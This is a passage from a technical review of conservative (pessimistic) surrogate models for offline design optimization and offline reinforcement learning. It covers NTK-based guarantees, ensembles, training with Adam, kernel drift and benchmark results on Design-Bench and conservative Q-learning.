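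The width must again grow at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of records. For the 25,009 robot bodies in Trabucco and colleagues' dataset, that is about 10⁴⁴ units, while their network has 2,048. In their experiments on simulated robots, Nguyen-Tang and Arora used σ = 0.01 and ten networks. They also added a penalty on unrecorded actions, because the method struggled to learn any good policy without it. They argue that continuous action spaces require a penalty of this kind because the data can never cover every action. With the penalty, VIPeR averaged 78.2 over fifteen datasets, compared with 67.35 for conservative Q-learning.

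### Pessimism over every model that fits the data

A designer can drop the NTK assumption by specifying a class of possible objectives instead. The version space is the set of all models g in the class whose squared error on the data is at most some threshold ε. At each input, the lower bound is the lowest value that any of these models predicts:

ℓ(x) = min { g(x) : g in the class, mean squared error of g ≤ ε }.

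If the true objective is in the version space, then ℓ(x) ≤ f(x) at every x. When ε = 0, ℓ is the Lipschitz envelope if the function class is all L-Lipschitz functions, and the sharper kernel bound if the class is all functions with norm at most B.

*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced this approach for policies. It finds the lowest value that any single model in the version space assigns to the whole policy, instead of taking a separate minimum at each state and action. In the line example with B = 0.5, the separate lower bounds for designs at x = 1 and x = 3 are 0.5 and 1.3, which average 0.9. But every line through (2, 1) gives these two designs an average of 1, because changing the slope raises one value and lowers the other by the same amount. A bound on an average can therefore be tighter than the average of pointwise bounds.

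*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey of such guarantees, gives the current form of the result. The chosen policy falls short of any comparison policy by at most a multiple of √(C·ln(|F||Π|/δ)/n), where |F| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate models and policies. The coverage constant C concerns only the comparison policy, so a designer can compare the result with a good design that the data cover well, even if they don't cover the best one. One of the theorem's assumptions makes the lower bound valid, and another makes it tight. With only one decision, both just require the true objective to be in the class.

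The designer still has to choose ε. With 1,000 independent Gaussian measurement errors of standard deviation 0.1, the true objective's mean squared error is at most 0.0108 with 95% probability, so setting ε to 0.0108 keeps it in the version space with the same probability. However, a flexible network could fit 999 labels exactly and miss the last by about 3.3 without exceeding ε, so the lower bound at that design could be about 3.3 below its recorded value. If the class contains only an approximation to the true objective, ε must also cover the approximation error, and *Bellman-consistent Pessimism* acknowledges that setting its threshold requires knowing this error.

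Computing ℓ(x) requires a new minimization for every candidate x. The survey suggests replacing the limit on the error with a penalty for it. For a designer who cares about the average over the ascent points, this means minimizing

α·E_μ[g] + ½·(mean squared error of g),

which is conservative training without the term that raises predictions at recorded designs.

This form gives a short proof of the expected lower bound. If the labels are exact, the true objective has zero error, so its total loss is α·E_μ[f]. The minimizer f̂ has a total loss no higher than that, and its error cannot be negative, so E_μ[f̂] ≤ E_μ[f] for every α > 0. With noisy labels, E_μ[f̂] can exceed E_μ[f] by at most the noise's mean square divided by 2α.

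The proof also holds when the ascent points move during training, if training settles on a surrogate that minimizes the objective for its own ascent points. The earlier counterexample used f(x) = −x, f̂(x) = wx and one recorded design at 2. The surrogate trained on the full conservative objective at α = 4 overestimated by 0.75. Without the raising term, the slope settles at −1.5 and the ascent point at 0.5. The prediction there is −0.75 and the true value is −0.5, so the lower bound holds.

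This guarantee requires the class to contain the true objective. Training must reach a total at least as low as the true objective's, which gradient descent on a network does not ensure. The class must also limit how far predictions can fall at the ascent points, for example through an enforced Lipschitz constant, because otherwise no minimizer exists.

### Ensembles and shared targets

Another common approach is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights, then subtract a multiple of the standard deviation of their predictions from the average prediction. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) found that one popular version in reinforcement learning can raise estimates instead of lowering them.

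As in conservative Q-learning, each training target includes an estimate for the next state. With independent targets, each network uses its own estimate. With shared targets, every network uses the same pessimistic estimate, the ensemble's average minus its standard deviation. Theorem 3.1 compares the two in the NTK regime. Let the matrix C describe how the predictions at next states respond to the targets at recorded states, and let γ be the discount factor. Repeated training multiplies errors by

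1 + γC + γ²C² + …

With independent targets, this sum acts on each network's random error before we take the standard deviation. The penalty is therefore a standard deviation and can't be negative. With shared targets, the sum acts on the standard deviations themselves, so the penalty can become negative because C can have negative entries.

Suppose there are two next states with standard deviations 1 and 0.2, γ = 0.5, and C has a single nonzero entry of −1, so raising the target associated with the first state by 1 lowers the prediction at the second by 1. With shared targets, the penalty at the second state is 0.2 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.3, so the supposedly pessimistic estimate is 0.3 above the estimate without pessimism. With independent targets and uncorrelated errors, the penalty is √(0.2² + 0.5²) = 0.54. The penalty in conservative training can also raise the estimate, for a similar reason.

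Ghasemipour and colleagues used linear models on 1,000 small random datasets and discarded the cases in which training could diverge. In 221 of the runs, shared targets gave a negative penalty for at least one state and action. On harder tasks, where a simulated robot must find its way through a maze, shared targets failed completely. On the two largest mazes, 64 networks with independent targets scored 72.6 and 71.4, against 39.6 and 47.5 for the best earlier method in the comparison and about 15 for conservative Q-learning. The method with independent targets also needed a conservative penalty on some datasets, especially those with a narrow range of behavior.

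Shared targets can be safe. VIPeR's basic algorithm trains all M networks on the same pessimistic target, but it adds enough noise for the proof to cover the fitting error at every step.

In offline optimization there is no next state, so every network trains on the recorded values. The NTK formula then implies that the networks' disagreement depends on their starting weights and the recorded inputs but not on the recorded values. Converting the values from kilograms to grams multiplies the average prediction by a thousand but does not change the disagreement.

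In the line example, if w and b start as independent standard normal draws, gradient descent takes each network to the line through (2, 1) closest to its starting values of w and b. The predictions at x = 3 then average 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.447, which are exactly the kernel prediction and uncertainty. Subtracting c standard deviations from the average therefore gives a valid lower bound if c ≥ B. For wide networks, the match is not exact because the starting predictions generally don't vary as the tangent kernel describes. Ghasemipour and colleagues prove that independent targets put the estimate below the ensemble's average, but they don't prove that it falls below the true value.

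### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Main condition | Unknown constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel bound | f at every input | f in the kernel's function space | B |
| NeuraLCB | Shortfall of the policy | Width of about n¹⁰; data cover the best actions | κ |
| VIPeR | f at finitely many inputs, up to ι | Width of about n¹⁰; f in the NTK's function space | B |
| Version space | f at every input | f in the chosen class | ε, unless the noise is known |
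| Independent ensemble | The ensemble's own average | NTK regime | Multiplier needed to reach f |
| Conservative training, corrected | Average of f over fixed ascent points | Linear in parameters; features include constants; full minimization | Smallest safe α |

With noisy data, the guarantees for the kernel bound, VIPeR and the version space hold with a chosen probability if their constants are large enough. The corrected conservative bound can also hold for a finite dataset, but α must be large enough to offset the error that noise adds to the unpenalized fit.

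A pointwise bound also doesn't depend on how the search works, whereas the conservative guarantee covers only one distribution of ascent points. The designer can compute the pointwise bound once, run any number of ascent steps and restart from other designs, and the bound still holds at the input the search returns.

The computation required is a weaker argument for conservative training than it may seem. With fixed features, the designer can compute the same uncertainty from a matrix of kernel values between recorded designs instead of from Λ, which would take some 74 terabytes to store for the robot-body network, with its roughly 4.3 million parameters. For 25,009 designs, the kernel matrix takes about 2.5 gigabytes, and inverting it takes on the order of 10¹³ operations, which modern hardware can easily do. The number of operations grows with the cube of the number of records, which is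 why Nguyen-Tang and colleagues fitted their kernel baseline to only the first 1,000.

Ensembles can also be fast enough to be practical. In Ghasemipour and colleagues' timings, an ensemble of four networks trained at 0.64 times the speed of a single network, and an ensemble of 64 trained at 0.11 times that speed. Conservative Q-learning trained at 0.27 times, slower than the smaller ensemble. Ensembles that share most of their weights were faster than 64 separate networks, but they were unreliable on the mazes.

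## How practical training departs from the assumptions

Proposition 1 describes an idealized version of conservative training. In their experiments, Trabucco and colleagues trained the same kind of network on every task, after rescaling the inputs and recorded values to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Almost every part of their training procedure differs from the corresponding assumption.

| Published recipe | Assumption in the theorem |
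|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 2,048 units | NTK regime |
| Adam optimizer, learning rate 10⁻³ | Gradient descent, small learning rate |
| 50 passes through the data (epochs) | Infinitely many training steps |
| 50 ascent steps without noise | End points with positive density at every input |
| Recorded designs with their labels | Smoothed density D̄, with a label at every input |
| α changes during training | α "sufficiently large" |
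| No limit on the weights | Surrogate is L̂-Lipschitz, with L̂ much larger than L |

The public code, *design baselines* (Trabucco, 2020), differs from the paper in some details. Its scripts set the learning rate to 0.0003 and use ordinary ReLU units instead of leaky ones. They also set the Gaussian noise on the training inputs and the entropy term on the ascent points to zero, so the theorem's smoothing is available in the code but turned off.

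Fifty epochs is a fairly short training run, with about 3,700 parameter updates. The training set contains only the 10,004 lowest-scoring of the 25,009 robot bodies, and the scripts hold out 500 of these for validation and use batches of 128. The stopping time can matter. In an earlier example, a line that started at the exact fit overestimated the objective for 25 steps before it became a lower bound.

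The ascent's step size is also larger than 0.05. According to the paper's appendix, it is 0.05√d, where d is the number of input coordinates, which gives 0.39 for the robot body and 3.6 for the controller with 5,126 weights. In the example with a spurious slope of 0.1 in each of sixty coordinates, fifty steps would cover a distance of 15 instead of 1.94. On the rescaled inputs, a distance of 15 is about twice the typical distance between a recorded design and the average one.

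### How training chooses α

To adjust α automatically, Trabucco and colleagues set a limit τ on the gap between two averages. Training minimizes the regression error subject to

E_μ[f̂] − E_D[f̂] ≤ τ,

where D is the set of recorded designs. They use τ = 0.5 for continuous tasks and τ = 2.0 for discrete ones. Because they rescale the recorded values, τ is a number of standard deviations.

The penalty weight α is a Lagrange multiplier that enforces this limit. After each update, α rises if the gap exceeds τ and falls if the gap is smaller, but never below zero. With a learning rate of 0.01 and plain gradient steps, a gap of 1.5 and a τ of 0.5 would raise α by 0.01 per update. If ordinary regression already satisfies the limit, α falls to zero and the penalty disappears.

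Suppose training settles with α above zero. The gap must then equal τ, since otherwise α would still be moving. The output bias also makes the average prediction over the data equal the average label, which is 0 after rescaling. Therefore

E_μ[f̂] = τ.

The expected lower bound then holds exactly when the true values of the ascent points average at least τ standard deviations above the mean of the recorded designs. If the recorded values were normally distributed, a value 0.5 standard deviations above the mean would exceed 69% of the data, and a value 2.0 above would exceed 98%. The training procedure does not test whether the ascent points are that good.

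The earlier example, a line fitted to labels −1 and −3 at x = 1 and x = 3, shows how this can fail. The labels already have standard deviation 1. One ascent step of size 1 produces a gap of w², where w is the slope, so τ = 0.5 gives w = −0.71 and α = 0.41. The average prediction at the ascent points is −1.5. If the true objective is f(x) = −x, the true average is −1.29 and the lower bound holds. If it is the piecewise linear function from the same example, which falls where the fitted line rises, the true average is −2.71 and the surrogate overestimates by 1.21. The data are identical in both cases, so training produces the same α.

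A smaller τ gives a larger α, but it cannot produce a lower bound when the search makes designs worse. At τ = 0, the average prediction at the ascent points equals the average label, which is too high for designs that are worse than the data. A negative τ would require ascents to lower the average prediction, which small steps never do, so α would grow without limit.

Trabucco and colleagues chose this constraint because it works across tasks with different scales. A larger τ allows a wider gap and so weakens the penalty. When they varied τ, larger values made the search more stable over many steps, so their experiment doesn't suggest that the most conservative surrogate is the safest to search.

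### Whether training differentiates through the ascent

When computing the gradient, a training step can treat the ascent points as fixed, as the proof does, or also account for how they move when the parameters change. The older of two versions in *design baselines* passes a setting called "lookahead_backprop" to the training procedure, along with the number of lookahead steps. The name suggests that this setting selects between the two gradients. The run scripts for the newer version have no such setting and do not show which gradient it uses.

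For the line above, differentiating through the ascent doubles the penalty's effect on the slope, so α settles at 0.21 instead of 0.41, but the constraint still produces the same line. With a curved surrogate, the gradients computed with and without differentiating through the ascent can point in different directions and lead to different surrogates.

The condition E_μ[f̂] = τ holds either way, because changing the output bias doesn't move the ascent points.

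### Why Adam changes the kernel calculation

Gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A parameter with consistently small gradients therefore moves about as far as one with large gradients.

If the scaling factors stayed fixed and Adam used only the current gradient, the prediction would still follow a kernel formula, with the weighted kernel

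Σⱼ pⱼ · ∂ⱼf̂(x) · ∂ⱼf̂(x′).

Here ∂ⱼf̂ is the slope of the prediction with respect to parameter j, and pⱼ is that parameter's scaling factor. This kernel is also positive semidefinite because the factors are positive. But the factors depend on past gradients, which depend on the labels and the penalty. The regression and penalty parts of a step therefore don't separate the way they do in the proof.

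Training with Adam instead of gradient descent changes the solution even for a linear model. In the earlier example with one design at x = 2 and value 1, gradient descent takes the line f̂(x) = wx + b from w = b = 0 to w = 0.4 and b = 0.2, which predicts 1.4 at x = 3. The gradient for w is always twice the gradient for b, but Adam's scaling removes this difference, so w and b stay equal and both end at 1/3, which predicts 1.33. The neural tangent kernel is constant for this model, but it predicts 1.4, which is wrong for Adam.

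Adam can also make the penalty's effect abrupt rather than gradual. On the first step, the running averages contain only the current gradient, so every parameter moves by the learning rate in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient. Suppose the regression gradient for w is −3 and the penalty adds 2α. For any α below 1.5, the total is negative and w rises by as much as it would without the penalty. Once α exceeds 1.5, w falls by that amount instead. Later steps respond more smoothly because the averages include earlier gradients.

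Training with Adam can settle at the same points as training with gradient descent, namely those where the full gradient is zero. The conclusion about τ therefore still holds approximately for a network trained with Adam, apart from the effects of random batches, but the formula for each individual step does not.

### Finite width and feature learning

Kernel drift is the change in the neural tangent kernel during training. It matters because the kernel depends on what the hidden units compute, and a network whose hidden units change is no longer linear in its parameters. The forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features* defines feature learning as hidden units coming to represent things that matter for the task, such as curves in an image.

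This process stops in the infinite-width limit for the same reason that the network becomes linear. With N hidden units, each needs to change by only about 1/√N to fit the data, or about 0.02 for N = 2,048. A commenter on the post objected that useful features might be combinations of many units, which could change even if no single unit does. The post's author agreed that some combinations change substantially, but replied that the kernel, which determines further learning, does not.

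Trabucco and colleagues' network looks like a good candidate for the NTK regime because it is wide and has only two hidden layers. According to one of the comments, a network approaches the NTK limit as the ratio of its depth to its width goes to zero. Jacot and colleagues trained a narrower network whose kernel visibly changed and a wider one whose kernel stayed nearly constant, and the width of Trabucco and colleagues' network is between the two.

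However, the argument for small changes assumes gradient descent. With Adam at a learning rate of 10⁻³, the first step changes nearly every weight by 0.001, however many weights there are. Each hidden unit in the second layer has 2,048 incoming weights, and their changes can all push its input in the same direction. With the default initialization of the layers in the public code, a first step on a single design could change that input by about 1.4 times its typical size. The code's lower learning rate and ordinary ReLU units reduce the change to about a third of the typical size. A batch of 128 designs would usually have a smaller effect, since the designs' gradients point in partly different directions.

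At a fixed learning rate, this ratio is proportional to the width, so a wider network could be further from the NTK regime. To approach the regime with Adam, a designer would have to lower the learning rate as the network gets wider. This calculation covers only the first step and doesn't measure how much the kernel changes over a whole run, but it shows that a width of 2,048 alone doesn't justify assuming a fixed kernel.

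A changing kernel also undermines the corrected lower bound derived earlier, which assumes fixed features. If hidden units change, the penalized and unpenalized networks end up with different features, and a single formula no longer relates their predictions. The penalty could become stronger if the network learns features that distinguish ascent points from recorded designs. But in the small model f̂(x) = uvx, a penalty step shrank the kernel, which weakened later steps.

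### What experiments show about the kernel

The most recent extension of the theory comes from reinforcement learning. In *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026) prove that the kernel of an infinitely wide network stays constant even when the training data change from batch to batch, provided the total training signal stays finite. They also derive a formula for the network's predictions after any sequence of batches.

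This brings the theory closer to conservative training, where the ascent points change after every update but form a fixed, finite list during each update. But the formula takes the batches as given, whereas the ascent points depend on the surrogate's gradients. It also assumes continuous gradient descent between batch changes, so it does not cover Adam.

St-Arnaud and colleagues tested their formula by using it in place of a network to predict rewards in a small grid world, where an agent must pick up a key and unlock a door to reach its goal. The training loss jumped whenever new data arrived, then quickly fell to nearly zero. This shows that the infinitely wide model can learn from changing data, but the experiment did not measure how far the kernel of an ordinary network drifts.

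A second experiment used the formula to find the situation and action with the highest or lowest predicted value, then measured the real reward there. After 1,000 learning steps on an 8 × 8 grid, this raised one agent's average score from 0.74 to 1.02, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.22. The search helps here because observing the real reward corrects wrong predictions. The same search causes the problem in offline optimization, where no such correction follows.

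*Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence that kernels change. The paper computes the kernel of trained Q-functions on a pendulum task and on the one-legged robot Hopper, comparing the parameter gradient at one reference action with the gradients at all other actions in the same state. After training on medium-quality data with varied actions, the kernel was high near the reference action and fell with distance. After training on expert data, whose actions were nearly all alike, it was almost equally high everywhere.

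In the NTK regime, training on different data would have produced the same kernel, because the limiting kernel does not depend on the data. Kim and colleagues were studying how Q-functions generalize, not testing this prediction, and they don't report how much each kernel changed during training. But a fixed kernel is hard to reconcile with how much the kernels differed after training on different data.

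A comment under *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* describes an earlier study that computed the kernel of finite networks and compared the accuracy of the kernel's solution with that of the trained network. The kernel's accuracy was lower by 0.5 percentage points on handwritten digits, 13 on small photographs and 18 on a subset of ImageNet. Much wider networks narrowed the gap but did not close it, and the weights diverged from the predicted path even on the digits. These figures are second-hand and concern image classifiers. Fully connected surrogates that take sixty numbers as input may behave more like the digit classifier, but the kernel also has to be accurate at the ascent points, which lie outside the data.

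### Where the kernel remains useful

A kernel that has drifted still describes the next small gradient-descent step. Kim and colleagues used it this way, and their finding suggests a weakness of conservative training. If the kernel has almost the same value for every pair of inputs, lowering the predictions at ascent points lowers those at recorded designs by almost the same amount. Raising the predictions at recorded designs then cancels most of this change, so the penalty has little effect.

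The penalty could fail to distinguish recorded designs from ascent points if the recorded designs are all alike. The training set for Trabucco and colleagues' protein task contains 5,000 variants of one natural protein, all from between the 50th and 60th percentiles of fluorescence. These data resemble the expert data in Kim and colleagues' experiments, although rescaling the values magnifies the small differences between the proteins. A designer could check for this problem by computing the kernel between recorded proteins and ascent points.

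The kernel may also describe fine-tuning better than training from scratch. In the same comment thread, the post's author describes a study by Maddox and colleagues, who trained a network on one task and then used its kernel to learn others. They explained in a footnote that this prior training helped in practice because it produced good representations. The trained network's kernel thus contains features that the initial kernel lacks. If fine-tuning changes the parameters only a little, treating that kernel as fixed may be a reasonable approximation.

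Conservative training could use this in two stages. The designer would first train the network by ordinary regression, then freeze its hidden layers and apply the penalty only to the output layer. The surrogate is then exactly linear in its 2,049 trainable parameters, and the output bias can represent constants. If the designer also computes the ascent points once and keeps them fixed, the corrected lower bound applies at the minimum for a large enough α, and computing its restricted divergence requires only a 2,049 × 2,049 matrix. But the final search follows the slopes of the new surrogate, so it may end at points other than the fixed ascent points. The frozen layers also can't learn new features that would help the penalty.

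### Which assumptions a designer can meet or check

A designer can meet several assumptions by changing the training procedure. The public code already has a setting for smoothing the inputs, and adding moderate noise to the ascent would give the end points a density. Plain gradient descent with a small learning rate could replace Adam, but training would take longer. Freezing the hidden layers makes the kernel constant, and a constraint on the weights can enforce a chosen L̂. Not all of these changes improve the surrogate. Smoothing, for example, introduces label errors.

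The designer can check other assumptions on the trained network. To measure kernel drift, the designer can compute the kernel on a few hundred recorded designs and ascent points before and after training. Storing the robot-body network's parameter gradients for 300 inputs takes about 5 gigabytes. The designer can then use Bowman and Montúfar's bound to judge which error patterns the fixed-kernel calculation can describe.

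The proof needs the sign condition m_μ · (m_μ − m_D̄) ≥ 0 to hold at every step. This condition is even easier to check on the raw data, because each kernel mean takes only one gradient calculation. With Adam, the designer can instead take one step with the penalty and one without it from the same state, then compare the average predictions at the ascent points. The designer can tell whether training has settled by logging α, the gap and the average prediction over the data.

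The remaining assumptions concern the true objective away from the data, so they cannot be guaranteed by changing the network or verified by testing it. They cover the value of L, and therefore whether L̂ is much larger than L; the labels at noisy copies of the designs; and whether α is large enough to offset the overestimate at the ascent points. Building and measuring 100 randomly chosen ascent points would give an estimate of the surrogate's average error there, with a standard error one tenth of the standard deviation of the individual errors, but offline optimization does not allow new measurements.

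## What experiments show about conservative models

An offline designer cannot measure the ascent points, but a researcher testing a method on a benchmark can, because the benchmark can score any design. Researchers can therefore test whether conservative models lead to better designs and whether their predictions lie below the true values. Trabucco and colleagues studied the first question in detail. The clearest numbers on the second come from conservative Q-learning.

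### Results on seven design tasks

Trabucco and colleagues used seven tasks from Design-Bench, their collection of offline optimization problems. Four have continuous inputs: the robot bodies Ant and D'Kitty, the 5,126 weights of a controller for the one-legged robot Hopper, and the composition of a superconducting material. In the other three, the design is a sequence: a fluorescent protein, an eight-letter piece of DNA meant to bind to a particular protein (TF Bind 8), and a fifty-letter piece meant to raise a gene's output (UTR). On every task except Hopper, the training set leaves out the highest-scoring designs.

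Each method proposes 128 designs. Its score is the true value of the best one, averaged over eight runs, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest values in the full dataset. Conservative models averaged 0.985 across the seven tasks. The next best method, gradient ascent on the average prediction of several ordinary networks, reached 0.852. Conservative models were the only method to beat the best training design on every task. Conservative models and MINs, which train a network to generate a design for a requested score, each came first, or within one standard deviation of first, on four tasks.

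The average of 0.985 depends heavily on Hopper, because each overall figure is the plain mean of seven task scores and Hopper scores can be much larger than the others. The best earlier method scored 1.586 on Hopper, and conservative models scored about 1.3 times that, or a little over 2. On the other six tasks, conservative models average about 0.8, compared with 0.73 for gradient ascent on the averaged networks and 0.79 for CbAS, which combines a generative model of valid designs with a learned objective. So conservative training still beats the averaged networks without Hopper, but its lead over CbAS nearly disappears.

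The Hopper scores are also noisy. Gradient ascent on the averaged networks had a standard deviation of 0.454 across runs, and each recorded controller's score came from a single simulated run. If the benchmark also scores each proposal with a single run, the highest score among the 128 proposals is partly due to luck, so the optimizer's curse affects the evaluation too.

### The typical proposal

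The best of 128 designs can be excellent even when most of the others are poor. Trabucco and colleagues therefore also report the median proposal. Here conservative models averaged 0.590 and MINs 0.574, a much smaller lead. The individual tasks are more informative than the averages:

| Task | Best training design | Plain gradient ascent | MINs | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.618 | 0.519 |
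| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.887 | 0.885 |
| Hopper | 1.0 | 0.092 | 0.352 | 0.375 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.336 | 0.386 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.421 | 0.497 |
| UTR | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.585 | 0.608 |

On the three robot tasks, plain gradient ascent mostly produced bad designs, and conservative training prevented much of the damage. On the superconductor and TF Bind 8 tasks, the ordinary network extrapolated well, and the penalty reduced the gain.

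On four of the six tasks, the median conservative proposal scores within 0.05 of the best training design, possibly because the penalty keeps the search close to the good training designs where it starts. That would protect a designer when the surrogate extrapolates badly, but it would also miss some better designs when the surrogate extrapolates well.

In the Hopper row, the best conservative controller scored about twice as high as any recorded one, but the median scored well under half the recorded maximum. This is a very good result for a designer who can test 128 controllers, but perhaps not for one who can build only a single controller.

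Trabucco and colleagues also varied how many proposals each method could test. On Hopper, conservative models came close to their best result with 55 proposals. The ordinary network needed about twice as many to reach its own best result, which was lower.

### Why stable true values do not test the theorem

Trabucco and colleagues also tracked the true value of the designs at each step of the ascent. With an ordinary network, the designs improved at first and then got worse, so a good result required stopping at the right moment. With a conservative model, the true values stayed high as the ascent continued. This is useful because an offline designer has no way to find the right stopping point.

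These curves do not show that the lower bound holds, because a flat surrogate would produce the same ones. If the surrogate has small slopes, the search moves slowly and the true value changes little, whatever the surrogate predicts. In the earlier counterexample with f(x) = −x, the true value barely changed during the ascent at α = 36, yet the prediction was 1.71 too high.

All of these results are scores under the true objective. No figure or table in the paper compares a surrogate's prediction with the true value of the same design. The experiments therefore support the method as a way to find designs, but they do not test Proposition 1.

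### Measured value gaps in conservative Q-learning

Kumar and colleagues did make this comparison for their own method, conservative Q-learning. They averaged the trained Q-function's predicted value for its policy over the recorded states, then subtracted the discounted return that the policy earned in simulation, so a negative difference means the prediction was too low. They compared conservative Q-learning with ensembles, which use the lowest prediction of several networks, and with BEAR, which keeps the policy close to the recorded actions but does not penalize the predictions. The three datasets for the Hopper robot differ in how skilled the recorded policies were.

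| Dataset | Conservative Q-learning | Lowest of 2 networks | Lowest of 20 networks | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert | −43 | +3.7 million | +24,050 | +66 |
| Mixed | −11 | +15 million | +2,470 | +1,399 |
| Medium | −7 | +26 trillion | +885,000 | +4 |

Conservative Q-learning's estimates were too low on all three datasets, and every estimate from the other methods was too high. Larger ensembles generally did better, but not always. On the medium dataset, the overestimate rose from 438 million with four networks to 1.1 trillion with ten.

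On the medium dataset, BEAR's overestimate of 4 is smaller than conservative Q-learning's underestimate of 7. Keeping the policy near the data was enough for a fairly accurate estimate there, but not on the mixed dataset. The counterpart in offline optimization would be a very short search on an ordinary surrogate.

These measurements support the lower bound, but they cover only one robot, and the table gives no spread across runs. Theorem 3.2 guarantees a lower bound in every state, but the table reports an average over states, so some states could have been overestimated. The predicted and actual averages may also cover different states. If the actual return is counted from the start of an episode, as is usual, the predicted average includes many mid-episode states that the actual average leaves out.

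The ensembles overestimate enormously because Q-learning has a feedback loop, in which an overestimate at one state raises the training targets that depend on it. Suppose discounting multiplies an overestimate by 0.99 in each round of training, but choosing overrated actions increases it by 2%. The error then grows by about 1% per round, and after 1,000 rounds it is about 17,000 times its original size. Offline optimization has no such loop because its targets are recorded values, so a conservative penalty may help much less there than the table suggests.

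Kumar and colleagues also tracked the difference between the highest predicted value among several random actions and the predicted value of the recorded action during training. This difference was generally negative for conservative Q-learning. For BEAR it was positive, and on data from an expert policy it kept rising until the learned policy deteriorated. This matches the earlier first-order result that the penalty never widens the gap between penalized and recorded inputs. Both results compare predictions with each other, not with true values.

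### A tighter bound does not always give a better policy

The next table shows the same paper's underestimates with and without the raising term, alongside the policies' average returns.

| Dataset | Underestimate, full method | Underestimate, without raising term | Return, full method | Return, without raising term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert | 43 | 151 | 3,628 | 3,610 |
| Mixed | 11 | 23 | 1,563 | 865 |
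| Medium | 7 | 157 | 1,866 | 1,028 |

On the first dataset, removing the term made the estimate much lower and left the return almost unchanged. On the second, the estimate fell by only another 12, but the return dropped by 45%. This fits the earlier observation that subtracting a constant from every prediction doesn't change their ranking. The policy depends on how the predictions rank actions, which the average value gap doesn't measure.

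Whether the estimates are too low or too high also depends on a threshold τ, which Kumar and colleagues chose by inspection. Their method, like the later one for offline optimization, adjusts α to keep the difference between predictions below τ. They tried thresholds of 2, 5 and 10. With τ = 2, α sometimes rose into the millions and the estimates fell as low as about −1 million. On tasks with human demonstrations, the estimates sometimes rose above 1 million with τ = 10, while τ = 5 gave lower bounds. On the simulated robots, 5 and 10 both gave stable estimates.

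They made these choices by looking only at the predicted values on recorded data, which an offline designer can also do. The check works because a prediction of a million is obviously wrong. It would not reveal a 10% overestimate, which can look as plausible as a correct prediction.

### Where conservative models stand in 2026

Qian and colleagues compare 25 methods on five Design-Bench tasks. They omit the Hopper, protein and UTR tasks and add TF Bind 10, a version of the DNA-binding task with ten-letter sequences. Conservative models have a mean rank of 10.3, the eighth best, and plain gradient ascent has 12.0. Qian and colleagues took both methods' scores from an earlier comparison that used the same protocol. Each score is again the best of 128 proposals, averaged over eight runs.

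| Task | Best training design | Plain gradient ascent | Conservative model | Highest of the 25 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.273 | 0.916 | 1.712 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.853 | 0.949 | 0.971 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.510 | 0.460 | 0.535 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.985 |
| TF Bind 10 | 0.467 | 0.646 | 0.644 | 0.674 |

As in the 2021 results, conservative training greatly improves the robot bodies, especially Ant, while plain gradient ascent scores slightly higher on the other three tasks. On the two DNA tasks, the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. These results support using the penalty when a designer expects the ordinary surrogate to fail badly, but they give little reason to use it everywhere.

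The ranks make the differences between methods look larger than they are. On TF Bind 10, the conservative model is 0.030 below the best method, and its standard deviation is 0.052. On Ant, CMA-ES, an evolutionary search, has the highest score, with a standard deviation of 0.754. The comparison also omits Hopper, the task on which conservative models had their largest lead.

The two methods with the best mean ranks, 3.1 and 4.8, are not designed to underestimate the objective. Qian and colleagues' own method, which came first, arranges recorded designs into sequences that tend to improve, then trains a generative model to continue them. The runner-up is a ranking method. Evidently, a method does not need a lower bound to find good designs on this benchmark.

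Lyu and colleagues compare their ranking method only with methods published since 2024, which excludes conservative models. But their plots for the Branin function show predictions beside the true objective. The surrogate trained by ordinary regression flattened the landscape and missed high-scoring regions, particularly the one at the top left. A surrogate trained without any penalty can therefore underestimate the best designs, so an underestimate after conservative training is not necessarily due to the penalty. This result doesn't contradict the optimizer's curse, which concerns the designs that the surrogate itself rates highest.

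### When the true value is itself a prediction

On three of the seven original tasks, nobody can measure a newly proposed design, so another trained model supplies its "true" value. The protein task uses a transformer, the UTR task uses a convolutional network, and the superconductor task uses a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The benchmark trains these scoring models on the full datasets, including the designs it withholds from the methods under test. On held-out data, the rank correlation with measured values is 0.85 for the protein model and 0.86 for the UTR model. These correlations are reasonably good for designs similar to the recorded ones, but they are little evidence of accuracy on designs far from them.

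A scoring model can therefore hide an overestimate. Suppose the surrogate predicts 9 for a new protein, the scoring model gives 10, and the protein's true value is 6. The benchmark would record an underestimate of 1, although the surrogate's prediction is 3 too high. Such errors are plausible because the surrogate and the scoring model learn from overlapping data and may make similar mistakes.

The labels can also disagree with the scoring model at recorded designs. Trabucco and colleagues found this problem particularly serious on UTR, so they replaced the recorded values there with the scoring model's predictions. This makes UTR a consistent test of the mathematics, because the scoring model is then the objective, however well or badly it models the biology. They kept the measured labels for the protein and superconductor tasks, where a gap between predicted and "true" values would partly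 reflect the difference between the measurements and the scoring model.

The random forest also violates Proposition 1's assumption that the objective has a finite Lipschitz constant L, because its output is constant within small regions and jumps at their borders. In addition, it returns a score for any 86 numbers, even negative ones. These numbers count the atoms of each chemical element, but plain gradient ascent can make them negative.

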